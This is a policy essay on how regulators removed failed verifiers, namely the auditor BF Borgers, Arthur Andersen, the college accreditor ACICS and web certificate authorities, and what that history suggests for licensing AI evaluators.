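This is a reasonable compromise between letting all the old work stand, as the FCC did with test reports, and canceling it at once. Companies did not have to correct 1,500 filings in a few weeks, and new reports would eventually replace most of the bad audits. Until then, investors had to treat the old ones with suspicion. "Those audit opinions cannot be relied on, period," an accounting professor said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024).

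The timing was harder on clients. Their reports for the first quarter were almost due, and the usual extension was only five days. These were the dates for a typical small company whose financial year matched the calendar year:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 31 | First quarter ends |
| May 3 | SEC bars BF Borgers |
| May 15 | Quarterly report due |
| May 20 | Usual five-day extension ends |
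| June 14 | Special 30-day extension ends |

The SEC announced the longer extension on the evening of May 20, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Exemptive Order Providing Additional Time for Certain Registrants* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *SEC Gives Former BF Borger Clients More Time to File Reports* (2024) reported the SEC's explanation that there was "a finite number of qualified replacement accountants". The SEC already knew this on May 3, and it knew roughly how many clients the firm had. It was right not to leave a fraudulent auditor in place for another quarter, but it could have announced the ban and the extension together.

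Most BF Borgers clients found a new auditor fairly quickly. Accounting Today's *Collapse of BF Borgers unleashes flood of new SEC audit clients* counted 125 new engagements of these clients from April to June, or roughly three quarters of the companies the ban affected. Keohane (2024), in *Auditor changes roundup*, reported that 47 firms had taken on at least one former client and many other clients were still looking.

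The audit work could spread so widely because there were many small firms, all trained in the same standards, but AI has far fewer potential verifiers.

The new auditors could also cause problems. Two small firms each took on 14 former BF Borgers clients in a single quarter. The PCAOB's criticisms of BF Borgers included rapid growth without enough partners, and a firm with 100 or fewer clients might go three years without another inspection. After a removal, a regulator should first inspect the firms that gain the most clients.

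### Why earlier inspections did not stop BF Borgers

The PCAOB had found serious problems at BF Borgers in every inspection since 2017.

| Inspection year | Audits reviewed | Audits deficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 | 7 |
| 2019 | 9 | 8 |
| 2021 | 10 | 10 |
| 2022 | 11 | 11 |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), and the others from the law firm Hamilton & Associates' *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*. In total, 36 of 37 audits were deficient. If each of the firm's audits had been 40% likely to be deficient, the industry rate in 2022, the chance of finding ten deficient audits out of ten would have been about 1 in 10,000. The real chance was higher, because inspectors pick risky audits and a firm's failures tend to have common causes. Still, inspectors had clearly identified an unusually bad firm.

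Inspectors had come close to discovering the fraud in 2021, when they noticed that the firm's reviewers all shared one account for signing off on audits and that several other people could use it. The SEC later described a very similar practice as fabrication. The inspectors also found that one partner was responsible for 147 audits, and that the firm had grown from 80 to 168 public clients in two years without adding enough partners.

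Investors could not read any of this at the time. The PCAOB's report is dated December 22, 2022, and its criticisms of the firm's quality controls had to stay secret for at least a year, by which time the period of fraud identified by the SEC had ended. The secrecy gives firms a reason to fix problems if they care about their reputation. At BF Borgers, the secrecy protected the firm while it was signing up clients.

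More publicity might not have been enough, because a company that needs an audit only to satisfy the law may not mind a poor one. The first part of the report was already public and gave the deficiency rate of 100%, yet Vanover writes that the firm still had 173 public clients in January 2024 and that low fees attracted smaller companies. When reporters asked about the firm's record that April, its best-known client, Trump Media, called the coverage partisan.

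The PCAOB could have brought a disciplinary case against BF Borgers, since so many deficient audits would probably have counted as repeated negligence. It disciplined individual auditors at the firm in 2019 and 2022. But it was not required to act against the firm itself, whereas an EU authority would have had to investigate.

In the PCAOB's defense, high deficiency rates were common. Withum, another of the ten busiest firms, had a rate of 80% in 2022, and BDO had 66%. Revoking the registration of every firm with such a rate would have caused far more disruption than the SEC's ban did. Inspectors also couldn't show that any client's accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's files, not the client's books. They classified none of the ten audits in 2021 as having an incorrect opinion.

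Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, handled BF Borgers better. According to *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024), CPAB inspected two of the firm's audits in 2023 and found 19 significant faults. In November it prohibited the firm from accepting new Canadian clients and ordered it to appoint an independent monitor and tell its existing clients' audit committees about the restriction. The firm accepted a new client anyway and did not provide evidence that it had followed any of the orders. On April 8, 2024, CPAB ended the firm's right to audit public companies in Canada, 25 days before the SEC acted.

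The Canadian restrictions worked partly as a test. An honest firm with too much work would have hired the monitor and stopped growing. BF Borgers refused, which gave the regulator a simple reason to remove it without proving that it had faked audits. Removal was easier because BF Borgers had fewer than 50 Canadian clients, but the same approach would suit AI verifiers. If inspectors found serious faults, a temporary ban on new clients would limit the damage while they investigated, and existing clients would not need a new verifier immediately.

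### Arthur Andersen and a market of four firms

Small firms could replace BF Borgers but not Andersen, which was one of the five largest audit firms in the world. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice for destroying the Enron documents. Its clients began to leave long before the verdict. After a jury convicted it in June, Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August.

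In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions had defined the crime too loosely. By then the firm's clients had left and it had only a few hundred of its former 28,000 US employees, so winning the appeal did little to help it.

The SEC protected Andersen's clients more carefully than it later protected those of BF Borgers. On the day the charge against Andersen became public, the SEC announced that companies unable to get a finished audit from the firm in time could file unaudited accounts first and audited ones later. Companies could also keep using Andersen's old audit reports. This made sense because the charge concerned the destruction of documents related to one client, and nobody had shown that Andersen's other audits were fake.

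Andersen's collapse left four large firms, which audit nearly all of the biggest US companies. A company may have fewer than four options, because independence rules prevent a firm from auditing a client to which it sells certain consulting services. If one of the four collapsed, a company that bought such services from two of the others would have only one large firm to choose from.

Many critics argue that this makes the four firms almost impossible to remove, however badly they behave. The best evidence is KPMG, which admitted in 2005 that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in taxes. Prosecutors agreed not to put the firm on trial if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. The attorney general explained that convicting an organization can harm innocent workers and even the national economy.

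Regulators have milder options, such as banning a firm from taking new clients. In 2004 an SEC judge banned EY from accepting new public audit clients for six months because it had a business relationship with a company it audited, and EY survived easily. A suspension that also covers existing clients is much riskier for the firm. Japan suspended PwC's main affiliate there for two months in 2006 over an accounting fraud at a cosmetics company, and so many clients left that the affiliate closed the following year. PwC had set up a second Japanese firm, which took on many of those clients.

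When there are very few verifiers, regulators need to be able to restrict a firm's growth, fine it or replace its managers. Otherwise, they may have to choose between ignoring serious misconduct and leaving the firm's clients without a verifier. Regulators might face this choice under the FRONTIER Act.

### Disclosing a change of auditor

A public company can dismiss its auditor, but it cannot do so quietly. Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events, it must disclose the departure within four business days. The disclosure includes:

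- whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed;
- whether the auditor's reports for the past two years were unfavorable or qualified;
- any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not resolved it;
- certain warnings from the auditor, for example that it could no longer rely on what managers told it.

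The company must give the former auditor a copy of the notice and ask it for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The company must then publish the letter, normally within ten business days, even if the auditor disagrees. The company also files a second notice when it hires a new auditor, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

On Christmas Day 2025, Alt5 Sigma, a small financial technology company, dismissed its auditor less than three weeks after hiring it. Investors learned of the dismissal on December 29 from the company's filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Firm Tied to Trumps Axes Auditor in Latest Sign of Strife* (2025).

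The rule does not require a company to explain why it dismissed its auditor, so a company can replace a strict one without comment if there was no formal disagreement. Disclosure also does not stop a company from replacing its auditor repeatedly. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024) identified 13 companies that had each hired and fired auditors more than seven times in ten years. Disclosure does, however, let anyone see that pattern and avoid the shares.

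An auditor loses the right to reply if it has been at fault. The SEC let BF Borgers' former clients leave out the firm's letter of reply and state that the firm could no longer practice before the SEC.

A similar rule for AI evaluators should cover disagreements over access, methods and findings. Evaluators would probably also need a confidential version of the letter, because the disagreement might concern a dangerous capability.

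### Who can remove the overseer

After the PCAOB criticized a small accounting firm in Nevada, the firm and an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund, challenged the board's independence in a case that reached the Supreme Court. They argued that the president had less control over the PCAOB than the Constitution requires. At the time, the SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause.

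In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the board members' job protection, so the SEC can now remove them at any time without giving a reason. The Court left the PCAOB and its inspections in place.

SEC chairs of both parties have used this power. The SEC removed the head of the PCAOB in 2021 under a Democratic chair. His successor, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the Republican chair, Paul Atkins, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025). Her term would have run until October 2029 (Nicodemus, 2025).

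The ruling makes the PCAOB more accountable to elected officials but less able to resist pressure from them. An audit firm that dislikes strict inspections can lobby for new leaders at the PCAOB instead of improving its work. AI developers and verifiers could do the same under the FRONTIER Act, which lets a single political appointee revoke licenses.

### Expulsion by a private regulator

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned a more private regulator, a nonprofit to which nearly all stockbrokers that deal with the public must belong. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an earlier order and started a fast-track proceeding to expel it. An expulsion would have taken effect immediately, before any review by the SEC.

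In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that Alpine would probably go out of business while waiting for the review, which would effectively give a private organization the final say over whether a company could operate. The Constitution probably requires the government to make that final decision. In this preliminary ruling, the court let FINRA go ahead with its hearing and did not decide whether FINRA's other powers were lawful.

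The PCAOB largely avoids this problem because its sanctions are on hold during SEC review. But a firm like BF Borgers could keep auditing while its case was pending, unless the SEC lifted the hold. An AI law that lets a private accreditor decide who may work as a verifier should therefore include a fast government review before expulsion. In urgent cases, a few weeks would be enough if the accreditor could stop the verifier from taking new clients in the meantime.

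CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator* quotes the complaint that accountants rarely win PCAOB hearings because the PCAOB employs the hearing officers. Accountants might also lose because the PCAOB brings only strong cases, but using an outside hearing officer would remove the suspicion of bias with few drawbacks.

### The PCAOB in 2026

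Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB in 2025. Republicans proposed to cut off its funding and transfer its duties to the SEC, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Leader Defends Watchdog Under Threat From Congress* (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, saved the PCAOB for the time being by ruling that the plan did not belong in a budget bill, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*.

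Transferring the PCAOB's duties to the SEC would have removed a layer of bureaucracy but put some inspections at risk. Williams said the PCAOB's agreements with foreign regulators, including the one that lets it inspect audit firms in China, would not automatically pass to the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair defends audit regulator amid possible SEC takeover*.

The PCAOB survived with less money and mostly new leaders. Canadian Accountant reports that its budget fell by 9%, its staff by about 5%, and its board members' pay by roughly half. In June 2026 the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to change the inspection program (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The following month the PCAOB named 12 people to a council that will advise on the changes (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*).

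Some of the changes reduce outside scrutiny. The PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it announced that it would close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

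The PCAOB is still strict in some areas. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the board found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, and that Logothetis wants to make that inspection program permanent by early 2027. But the PCAOB relied on the SEC to remove BF Borgers, and a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee accuses the SEC of drastically cutting its enforcement. If that continues, the PCAOB will have to bring more of the difficult cases itself, with a smaller budget.

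## College accreditors and the two removals of ACICS

US colleges, like public companies, choose and pay the private organizations that check them. An accreditor reviews a college's teaching, finances and treatment of students, and the Department of Education decides which accreditors' approval counts for federal student aid. The Department withdrew this recognition from the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) in 2016, restored it in 2018 under a new administration, and withdrew it again in 2022 under the next one.

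### Why a college needs a recognized accreditor

Federal student grant and loan programs provide more than $100 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026). To take part in these programs, a college must have approval from a recognized accreditor, permission from its state, and certification from the Department.

Accreditors judge colleges' academic quality. Their standards must cover ten areas, including student achievement, teachers, recruiting and student complaints, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021). They must also monitor colleges between reviews and enforce their standards if a college falls short.

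Colleges that lose accreditation often close, because many of their students cannot pay without federal aid. This makes accreditors powerful, but it also makes them hesitate, because a strict decision could leave thousands of students without a college and the accreditor with one fewer paying member.

### How the Department reviews an accreditor

Part 602 of title 34 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires an accreditor to apply for renewal at least every five years. The procedure has six steps:

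1. Department staff examine the accreditor's files and any complaints about it, and watch it at work, sometimes without warning. They send it a draft report and allow at least 180 days for a reply.
2. The staff send their final report to the accreditor at least 30 days before a public meeting of the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI).
3. NACIQI hears from the staff, the accreditor and the public, then recommends a decision. The Secretary of Education, the House and the Senate each appoint six of its 18 members.
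4. A senior Department official decides within 90 days.
5. The accreditor has 30 days to appeal to the Secretary. An appeal puts the decision on hold.
6. If it loses, the accreditor can sue in federal court, but the removal stays in effect unless the court orders otherwise.

If an accreditor does not meet the criteria, the official must deny, limit, suspend or terminate its recognition. However, an accreditor that can comply within 12 months, or longer for good cause, may keep its recognition in the meantime. The EU's AI Act gives authorities a similar choice.

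The periods for the accreditor's reply, the notice before the meeting, the official's decision, the appeal and the official's answer to it add up to 360 days. The Secretary starts to consider the appeal only after that, with no deadline for finishing. Staff can also open a review before a renewal is due, whenever credible information raises concerns. In such a review, the accreditor gets 90 days to reply instead of 180, which shortens the total to about nine months.

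### Corinthian, ITT and the first removal

The Department first recognized ACICS in 1956. Most of its members were career colleges, many of them for-profit. They included campuses of Corinthian Colleges, which collapsed in 2015, and ITT Technical Institute, which closed in September 2016.

Students at both chains borrowed heavily, relying on the schools' reported job placement rates, meaning the share of graduates who found suitable work. The Department and California's attorney general had found that many Corinthian campuses falsified these rates, and 20 state attorneys general had investigated ITT over its placement rates and other figures.

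In June 2016, Department staff reported that ACICS failed to meet at least 21 of the recognition criteria. Walton (2018), in *Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools v. DeVos*, quotes the staff's finding that ACICS sometimes had "irrefutable evidence" that a college's placement rates were false or low and accredited the college anyway. In another instance, the Department had warned ACICS about student aid fraud at the Michigan Jewish Institute. ACICS itself found numerous faults there, but it renewed the accreditation "with admonishment" and did not report the faults to the Department.

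ACICS replied that it had set up a committee on at-risk colleges, which had already ordered three special visits and planned four more. But it did not form the committee until May 2016, a year after Corinthian collapsed.

The Department had missed an earlier chance to act. In 2011 it told ACICS to report on its compliance with 14 criteria. It accepted the report in 2013 and renewed ACICS's recognition for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General. The report probably documented ACICS's policies better than its enforcement of them, although ACICS may instead have become much worse after the renewal.

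NACIQI and the senior official both agreed with the staff in 2016, and ACICS appealed. On December 12, Secretary John King ended ACICS's recognition for "pervasive noncompliance". About 900 college locations with roughly 600,000 students had to find another accreditor or risk losing federal aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education's Withdrawal of Its Recognition of ACICS*.

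ITT closed before this decision could affect it, less than two weeks after the Department itself barred it from enrolling new students with federal aid. The Department could protect students from a bad college without first removing the accreditor, and an agency that oversees AI verifiers would benefit from a similar power over the verifiers' clients.

### The 36,000 pages that the Department did not read

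ACICS sued on December 15, 2016. Its best argument concerned how the Department had conducted its review, and had little to do with Corinthian or ITT. In March 2016, in the middle of the review, the Department had sent ACICS a long list of extra questions. ACICS asked for 45 more days because the answers would change more than 30 sections and 100 exhibits in its application.

The Department gave ACICS until May 16 to answer most of the questions. It added that staff could not review material submitted that late before the June meeting, so ACICS should be ready to return in the fall. But on May 4, before the answers had arrived, the staff sent a draft report that recommended removal.

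ACICS delivered 27 pages of answers and about 36,000 pages of documents on a flash drive. The U.S. Department of Education had told ACICS to leave this material out of its application, and in June the Department refused to postpone the decision. Its Office of Inspector General later found that staff had warned officials in the Under Secretary's office that there would be too little time to read everything, but the officials went ahead.

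On March 23, 2018, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the Department had broken the law by ignoring the material and other evidence about how ACICS verified placement rates. He sent the case back to the Secretary to consider this evidence. He did not decide whether ACICS deserved recognition, according to CAPPS's *Federal court orders Education Dept. to reconsider ACICS's fate*.

The Department had asked for the documents on the flash drive, so it could hardly call them irrelevant. Still, many were emails and old application files, and they might not have changed anybody's mind. A regulator also needs some protection against an accreditor that tries to overwhelm it with documents. The current rules would help, because they allow the Department to set reasonable limits on the length of submissions.

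Walton relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which also requires notice before an agency withdraws a federal license. An AI verifier that lost its license under the FRONTIER Act could therefore bring a similar challenge if the Under Secretary ignored its test records. Reading those records before deciding would take much less work than repeating the case two years later.

### Restoration in 2018

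Secretary Betsy DeVos restored ACICS's recognition on April 3, 2018, retroactive to December 2016, and reopened its application, according to Career Education Review's *ACICS Recognition Review Continues to be a Dynamic Process*. ACICS could submit new evidence until May 30.

The court had not ordered DeVos to restore ACICS's recognition. Student Defense's *Additional Evidence Submitted by ACICS to ED by May 30, 2018* points out that Judge Walton sent the 2016 decision back without canceling it. DeVos could therefore have left the removal in force while she reviewed the evidence.

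That would have been hard on the colleges, though. Those that still depended on ACICS had until June 12, ten weeks away, to find a new accreditor, and a judge had just found the decision unlawful. Ideally, DeVos would have given them more time while stopping ACICS from accrediting anyone new. But the law allows colleges no more than 18 months, so she might not have had the power to extend the deadline.

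A different senior official then reviewed the 21 criteria. She found that ACICS met 19 of them and could meet the other two within a year. DeVos accepted her findings in November 2018. Neither the Department's accreditation staff nor NACIQI reviewed the new evidence.

The Inspector General concluded that the rules and the court's order permitted this shortcut. Its inspectors checked six of the official's 21 conclusions and found that the evidence she cited supported all six. They also found that the Department's guidelines did not specify how much evidence an accreditor needed to prove compliance. This helps explain how two officials applied the same criteria and reached nearly opposite results, although the 2018 official had more recent evidence. The Inspector General recommended more than one layer of expert review, even where the rules do not require it.

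### Reagan National University and the second removal

In February 2020 USA Today reported that its journalists had visited Reagan National University in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and could find no students or teachers. ACICS had accredited the university. The advocacy group Student Defense later called it "a school that didn't even exist" (Student Defense (2022)).

This failure was much easier to understand than those at Corinthian and ITT. Detecting false placement rates requires tracing graduates and calling employers, but an unannounced visit should reveal an empty college. As with the French breast implants, outsiders discovered what the paid checker had missed.

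By 2021 the Department had four related inquiries into ACICS, according to its decision letter (U.S. Department of Education, 2021). Department staff again recommended removal, and NACIQI again agreed. On June 2 the senior official, Jordan Matsudaira, ended ACICS's recognition "effective immediately". The EDU Ledger's *Education Department Withdraws Recognition of Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* reports that he thought ACICS could not fix its administrative failures within a year.

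ACICS kept its recognition for another 14 months because it appealed. Secretary Miguel Cardona had recused himself, so the appeal went to his deputy, Cindy Marten. According to Career Education Review, ACICS told her that procedural defects and "prejudicial politicization" had tainted the process since 2016. Marten rejected the appeal on August 19, 2022. Ferguson (2022) quotes her as saying that ACICS's continuing failure to comply fully with a single criterion was enough to justify removal.

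| Step | First removal | Second removal |
|---|---|---|
| Final staff report | June 15, 2016 | January 2021 |
| NACIQI recommends removal | June 2016 | March 2021 |
| Senior official's decision | September 22, 2016 | June 2, 2021 |
| Appeal to the Secretary | October 2016 | July 2, 2021 |
| Final decision | December 12, 2016 | August 19, 2022 |
| Colleges' 18 months end | June 12, 2018 | February 19, 2024 |

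This time ACICS did not go to court. It maintained that it had substantially complied with any "objective, consistent, and reasonable interpretation" of the criteria, but announced on September 6 that it would dissolve (ACICS (2022)).

### Eighteen months to find a new accreditor

When an accreditor loses recognition, the Higher Education Act lets the colleges it accredited keep receiving federal aid for up to 18 months, twice the basic transition period in the EU's AI Act. Losing recognition does not cancel degrees students have already earned.

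During the 18 months after the first removal, colleges needed the Department's approval for major changes, such as opening new locations. A college that had no application in progress with another accreditor after 180 days could not give federal aid to students who enrolled from then on. This rule was sensible because it forced colleges to start looking for a new accreditor early and stopped them from recruiting students they might not be able to teach for long.

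Other laws could still restrict a college's federal aid during the 18 months. Many states require colleges to have a recognized accreditor, and in some of them a college could immediately lose its state authorization and, with it, its federal aid. Some states acted to prevent this in 2016. In certain fields, graduates also need a degree from an accredited program to take a licensing exam. The Department barred colleges from giving aid to new students in programs that no longer met such requirements.

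An AI law could have the same problem if procurement rules, insurance policies or other states' laws depend on a verifier's status. The U.S. Department of Education did at least write to state authorities and other accreditors about the effects on licensing and authorization, in its *Letter to Accrediting and Authorizing Agencies* (2022).

The number of students at ACICS colleges fell by more than 99% between the two removals.

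| Date | What ACICS accredited |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | About 900 locations with roughly 600,000 students |
| November 2018 | 97 institutions, which had received $930 million in aid in 2017–18 |
| August 2022 | 27 schools with 3,800 students, by the Department's count |
| September 2022 | 44 institutions with 67 campuses, by ACICS's count |

The last two rows probably differ because the Department counted only schools in the federal aid programs. The totals don't separate colleges that moved to another accreditor from those that closed or gave up federal aid, so they can't show how well the transition worked. They do show that the first removal permanently shrank ACICS, even though that removal was reversed. Colleges that had found another accreditor had little reason to return to ACICS when it might lose its recognition again.

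Weak colleges had difficulty finding a new accreditor. The Congressional Research Service reported that only five or six of the 37 accreditors whose approval could qualify a college for federal aid were realistic options for ACICS colleges. Officials expected the better colleges to find a new accreditor within 18 months and the weaker ones to struggle.

This prediction came true at Virginia College, a chain of career colleges. Another accreditor rejected the chain in 2018, but the rejection had much less effect because DeVos had just restored ACICS's recognition, which let the chain stay with ACICS and keep receiving aid. Months later, in December, ACICS suspended the chain's accreditation. The chain's parent company then closed all its campuses, and about 20,000 students had to find somewhere else to study.

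The rules only partly protect against an accreditor willing to take weak colleges. If the old accreditor has revoked or suspended a college's accreditation, or is in the process of doing so, the new one must explain to the Department why it accepted the college. But the Department removed ACICS largely because it had failed to discipline bad colleges, so many of them would have had a clean record, and a new accreditor would not have had to explain accepting them. AI laws should require a fresh assessment of a removed verifier's clients, especially those it never criticized.

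Students have better recourse than most people who rely on a failed verifier. If a college closes, its students can often have their federal loans canceled. Accreditors must also require a troubled college to prepare a "teach-out" plan, which lists other colleges where its students could finish their courses. But the accreditor has to approve the plan, and a careless accreditor may approve a bad one.

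### Does the procedure take too long?

ACICS's approval stopped counting for federal aid in February 2024, nearly eight years after the staff report of June 2016. Student Defense complained in June 2022 that a year had passed without a ruling on the appeal, while ACICS continued to operate (Student Defense (2022)).

The complaint about the appeal is fair. King decided the first appeal in about two months, but the second took more than 13, and the rules did not require Marten to decide faster. If she had had the same 90 days as the senior official, counted from the deadline for his reply, she would have had to decide by early November 2021. That would have saved more than nine months without taking any procedural rights from ACICS.

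Putting the decision on hold during an appeal is harder to criticize, because an accreditor that lost its recognition immediately and later won its appeal would already have lost many of its colleges. But an appeal also suspends milder measures, so a limit on an accreditor's recognition would not take effect until the appeal ended. A better rule would let the accreditor keep its existing colleges during an appeal but stop it from accepting new ones, as Canada's audit regulator did with BF Borgers.

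The worst delay resulted from the Department's attempt to act quickly in 2016. If it had waited for the fall meeting, it could have read the flash drive and deprived ACICS of the argument that won its case in 2018. Acting early saved the Department a few months, but ACICS survived until 2022.

The officials may have had a reason to hurry. If they had waited for a fall meeting, the Trump administration would probably have made the final decision, and it might have kept ACICS regardless of what the documents contained. So better procedure might not have removed ACICS any sooner, but it would have made the decision much easier to defend.

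The delays also did the most harm while ACICS was still large. In 2018 the colleges it accredited received almost $1 billion a year in federal aid. By the end of the second appeal, its colleges had only 3,800 students in total.

### Political control over accreditors

ACICS's history offers some support for the claim that politics decides which accreditors keep recognition. The Obama administration removed ACICS, the first Trump administration restored it and the Biden administration removed it again. But career staff and NACIQI, whose members are appointed by both parties, recommended removal both times, and the process that restored ACICS left them out.

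The second Trump administration has much broader plans. NPR's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) recalls that Trump promised in a 2023 campaign speech to use accreditation to reclaim universities from the "radical left". In April 2025, he signed Executive Order 14279, which told the Secretary to hold accreditors accountable for poor performance or for requiring colleges to discriminate unlawfully in the name of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), if necessary by ending their recognition.

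The Department soon showed it could influence a college without removing the college's accreditor. In June 2025 it told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia had violated civil rights law and no longer appeared to meet the accreditor's standards. The accreditor issued a warning to Columbia later that month. The accreditor may have had its own good reasons, but it also knew that the Department controlled its recognition.

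A new rule, which the Department completed on October 29, 2026, takes effect next July. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, reports that accreditors must consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and may not enforce DEI requirements that are illegal as the administration defines them. The August proposal also included these changes:

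- Accreditors must make decisions that are neutral on viewpoint and ideology, unless they have a religious mission.
- They must confirm that colleges comply with all federal and state laws.
- They must pay more attention to results such as graduation rates, licensing exams and earnings.
- Colleges can change accreditors more easily.

The administration argues that accreditors have neglected students while protecting themselves from competition. Nicholas Kent, the Department's senior official for higher education, called them a "cartel" (Blake, 2026, *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*). Since 1999, only four new accreditors have gained the power to grant the accreditation colleges need for federal aid (The EDU Ledger, *US Education Department Moves to Open Accreditation Market to New Competitors*). The Department has awarded nearly $15 million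 to support new accreditors and colleges that want to switch.

Accreditors dispute this. When Trump signed the order, the council that represents the largest of them rejected his account of their role but welcomed discussion of improvements. Dozens of higher education groups later argued that the rule would undermine review by other academics, make it too easy for new accreditors to qualify and intrude on colleges' independence. *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED's Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark* (Ha, 2026) adds that the rule would weaken accountability.

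The Department can reply that it negotiated most of the text with a committee of higher education representatives, but it answered the more than 7,000 public comments it received in just over a month and made no substantive changes. *The good, the bad, and the vague* (2026), by the free speech group FIRE, finds that the rule strengthens campus speech protections in some places and "invites trouble in others".

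The administration is right that the market needs more accreditors, because ACICS colleges had very few other accreditors to turn to in 2016. But new accreditors will no longer need two years of experience before they apply. They can instead show that they have standards, procedures and at least one application from a college or program. The Department will therefore have to judge some of them by their plans, and its 2013 review of ACICS suggests that documents can be very misleading.

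Competition can also help weak colleges find lenient accreditors. The Department acknowledged this risk when it loosened the rules in 2019. It now says that fairly few colleges switched, which is reassuring, but the new rule makes switching even easier.

The political grounds are more troubling than the easier entry. An official who ends an accreditor's recognition because it approved a college with no students can cite evidence that anyone can check. It is much harder to establish whether a college has enough intellectual diversity, and an accreditor that cannot predict the answer will probably try to please whoever is in office. The duty to confirm compliance with every law has a similar effect, because almost any dispute between a college and the government could become a complaint against its accreditor.

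AI verifiers could face the same pressure. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about politics might threaten the verifier that had approved it. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by limiting IVOs to catastrophic risks. A law that allowed removal for vague failures of "neutrality" or "integrity" would encourage such threats.

Some supporters of the administration's aims are uneasy about the reforms. Negus (2026), in *Rewriting the Rules of Accreditation*, defends their legal basis but warns that they "risk setting dangerous precedents" if a future Democratic administration responds in kind. It could keep much of the new system and apply its own view of which diversity policies are illegal.

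## Web certificate authorities removed by browsers

Websites, like colleges, choose the private organizations that vouch for them. A certificate authority confirms who controls a web address, and browser makers decide which authorities' certificates their browsers accept. They can remove an authority within days, without a hearing or an appeal. In their latest removals, they have protected the authority's clients by continuing to accept existing certificates until they expire.

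### How a browser uses a certificate

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The process starts before the visit:

1. The bank generates two linked digital keys, one secret and one public, and sends the public key to a certificate authority.
2. The authority checks that the bank controls the web address, then signs a certificate that links the address to the public key. For an "extended validation" certificate, it also checks the bank's legal identity.
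3. When the visitor arrives, the website sends the certificate to the browser and proves that it holds the secret key.
4. The browser checks the address, the expiry date and the signature. It accepts the signature only if it can trace it to an authority on its list.

If a check fails, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any address, so a bank that chooses its authority carefully can still fall victim to an impostor who tricks or hacks another authority.

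Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, each use a root program to decide which certificate authorities belong on their list of trusted authorities. The programs are named after the "root" certificates that identify the authorities. They require authorities to follow the Baseline Requirements, rules written by an industry forum of authorities and browser makers. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), an authority must also offer Chrome users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google can therefore remove an authority without proving misconduct if the risk outweighs the value.

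### Audits, public logs and open questioning

Every authority must hire an outside auditor each year and give the results to the browser makers. These audits can miss a lot. A security firm regularly audited and tested the Dutch authority DigiNotar before a hacker broke into it in 2011. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Prins (2011) nevertheless found outdated software on the company's public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers he investigated. A single weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates.

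Google responded to the DigiNotar case by developing public logs of certificates, known as Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each certificate to independent logs, from which nobody can secretly delete an entry. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome rejects a certificate without one. A bank can search the logs for its own web address and discover a certificate it never requested. Researchers can run software over millions of certificates to find those that break the rules.

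The logs show what is in a certificate, but not how carefully the authority checked the customer, so the audits are still necessary.

An authority that breaks a rule has to publish an incident report, normally on Mozilla's public bug tracker. The report must explain the cause and list the affected certificates, and anyone can question it there. This process is much more open than the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 75 compliance incidents in March 2026. Of these, 19 were audit findings, 17 involved certificates that the authority should not have issued in that form, and 14 were failures to disclose required information.

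| Authority | Removal announced | Existing certificates | The business afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (Netherlands) | August 2011 | Browsers rejected them within days | Bankrupt in September 2011 |
| Symantec (US) | July 2017 | Browsers rejected them in stages during 2018 | Symantec sold it to DigiCert |
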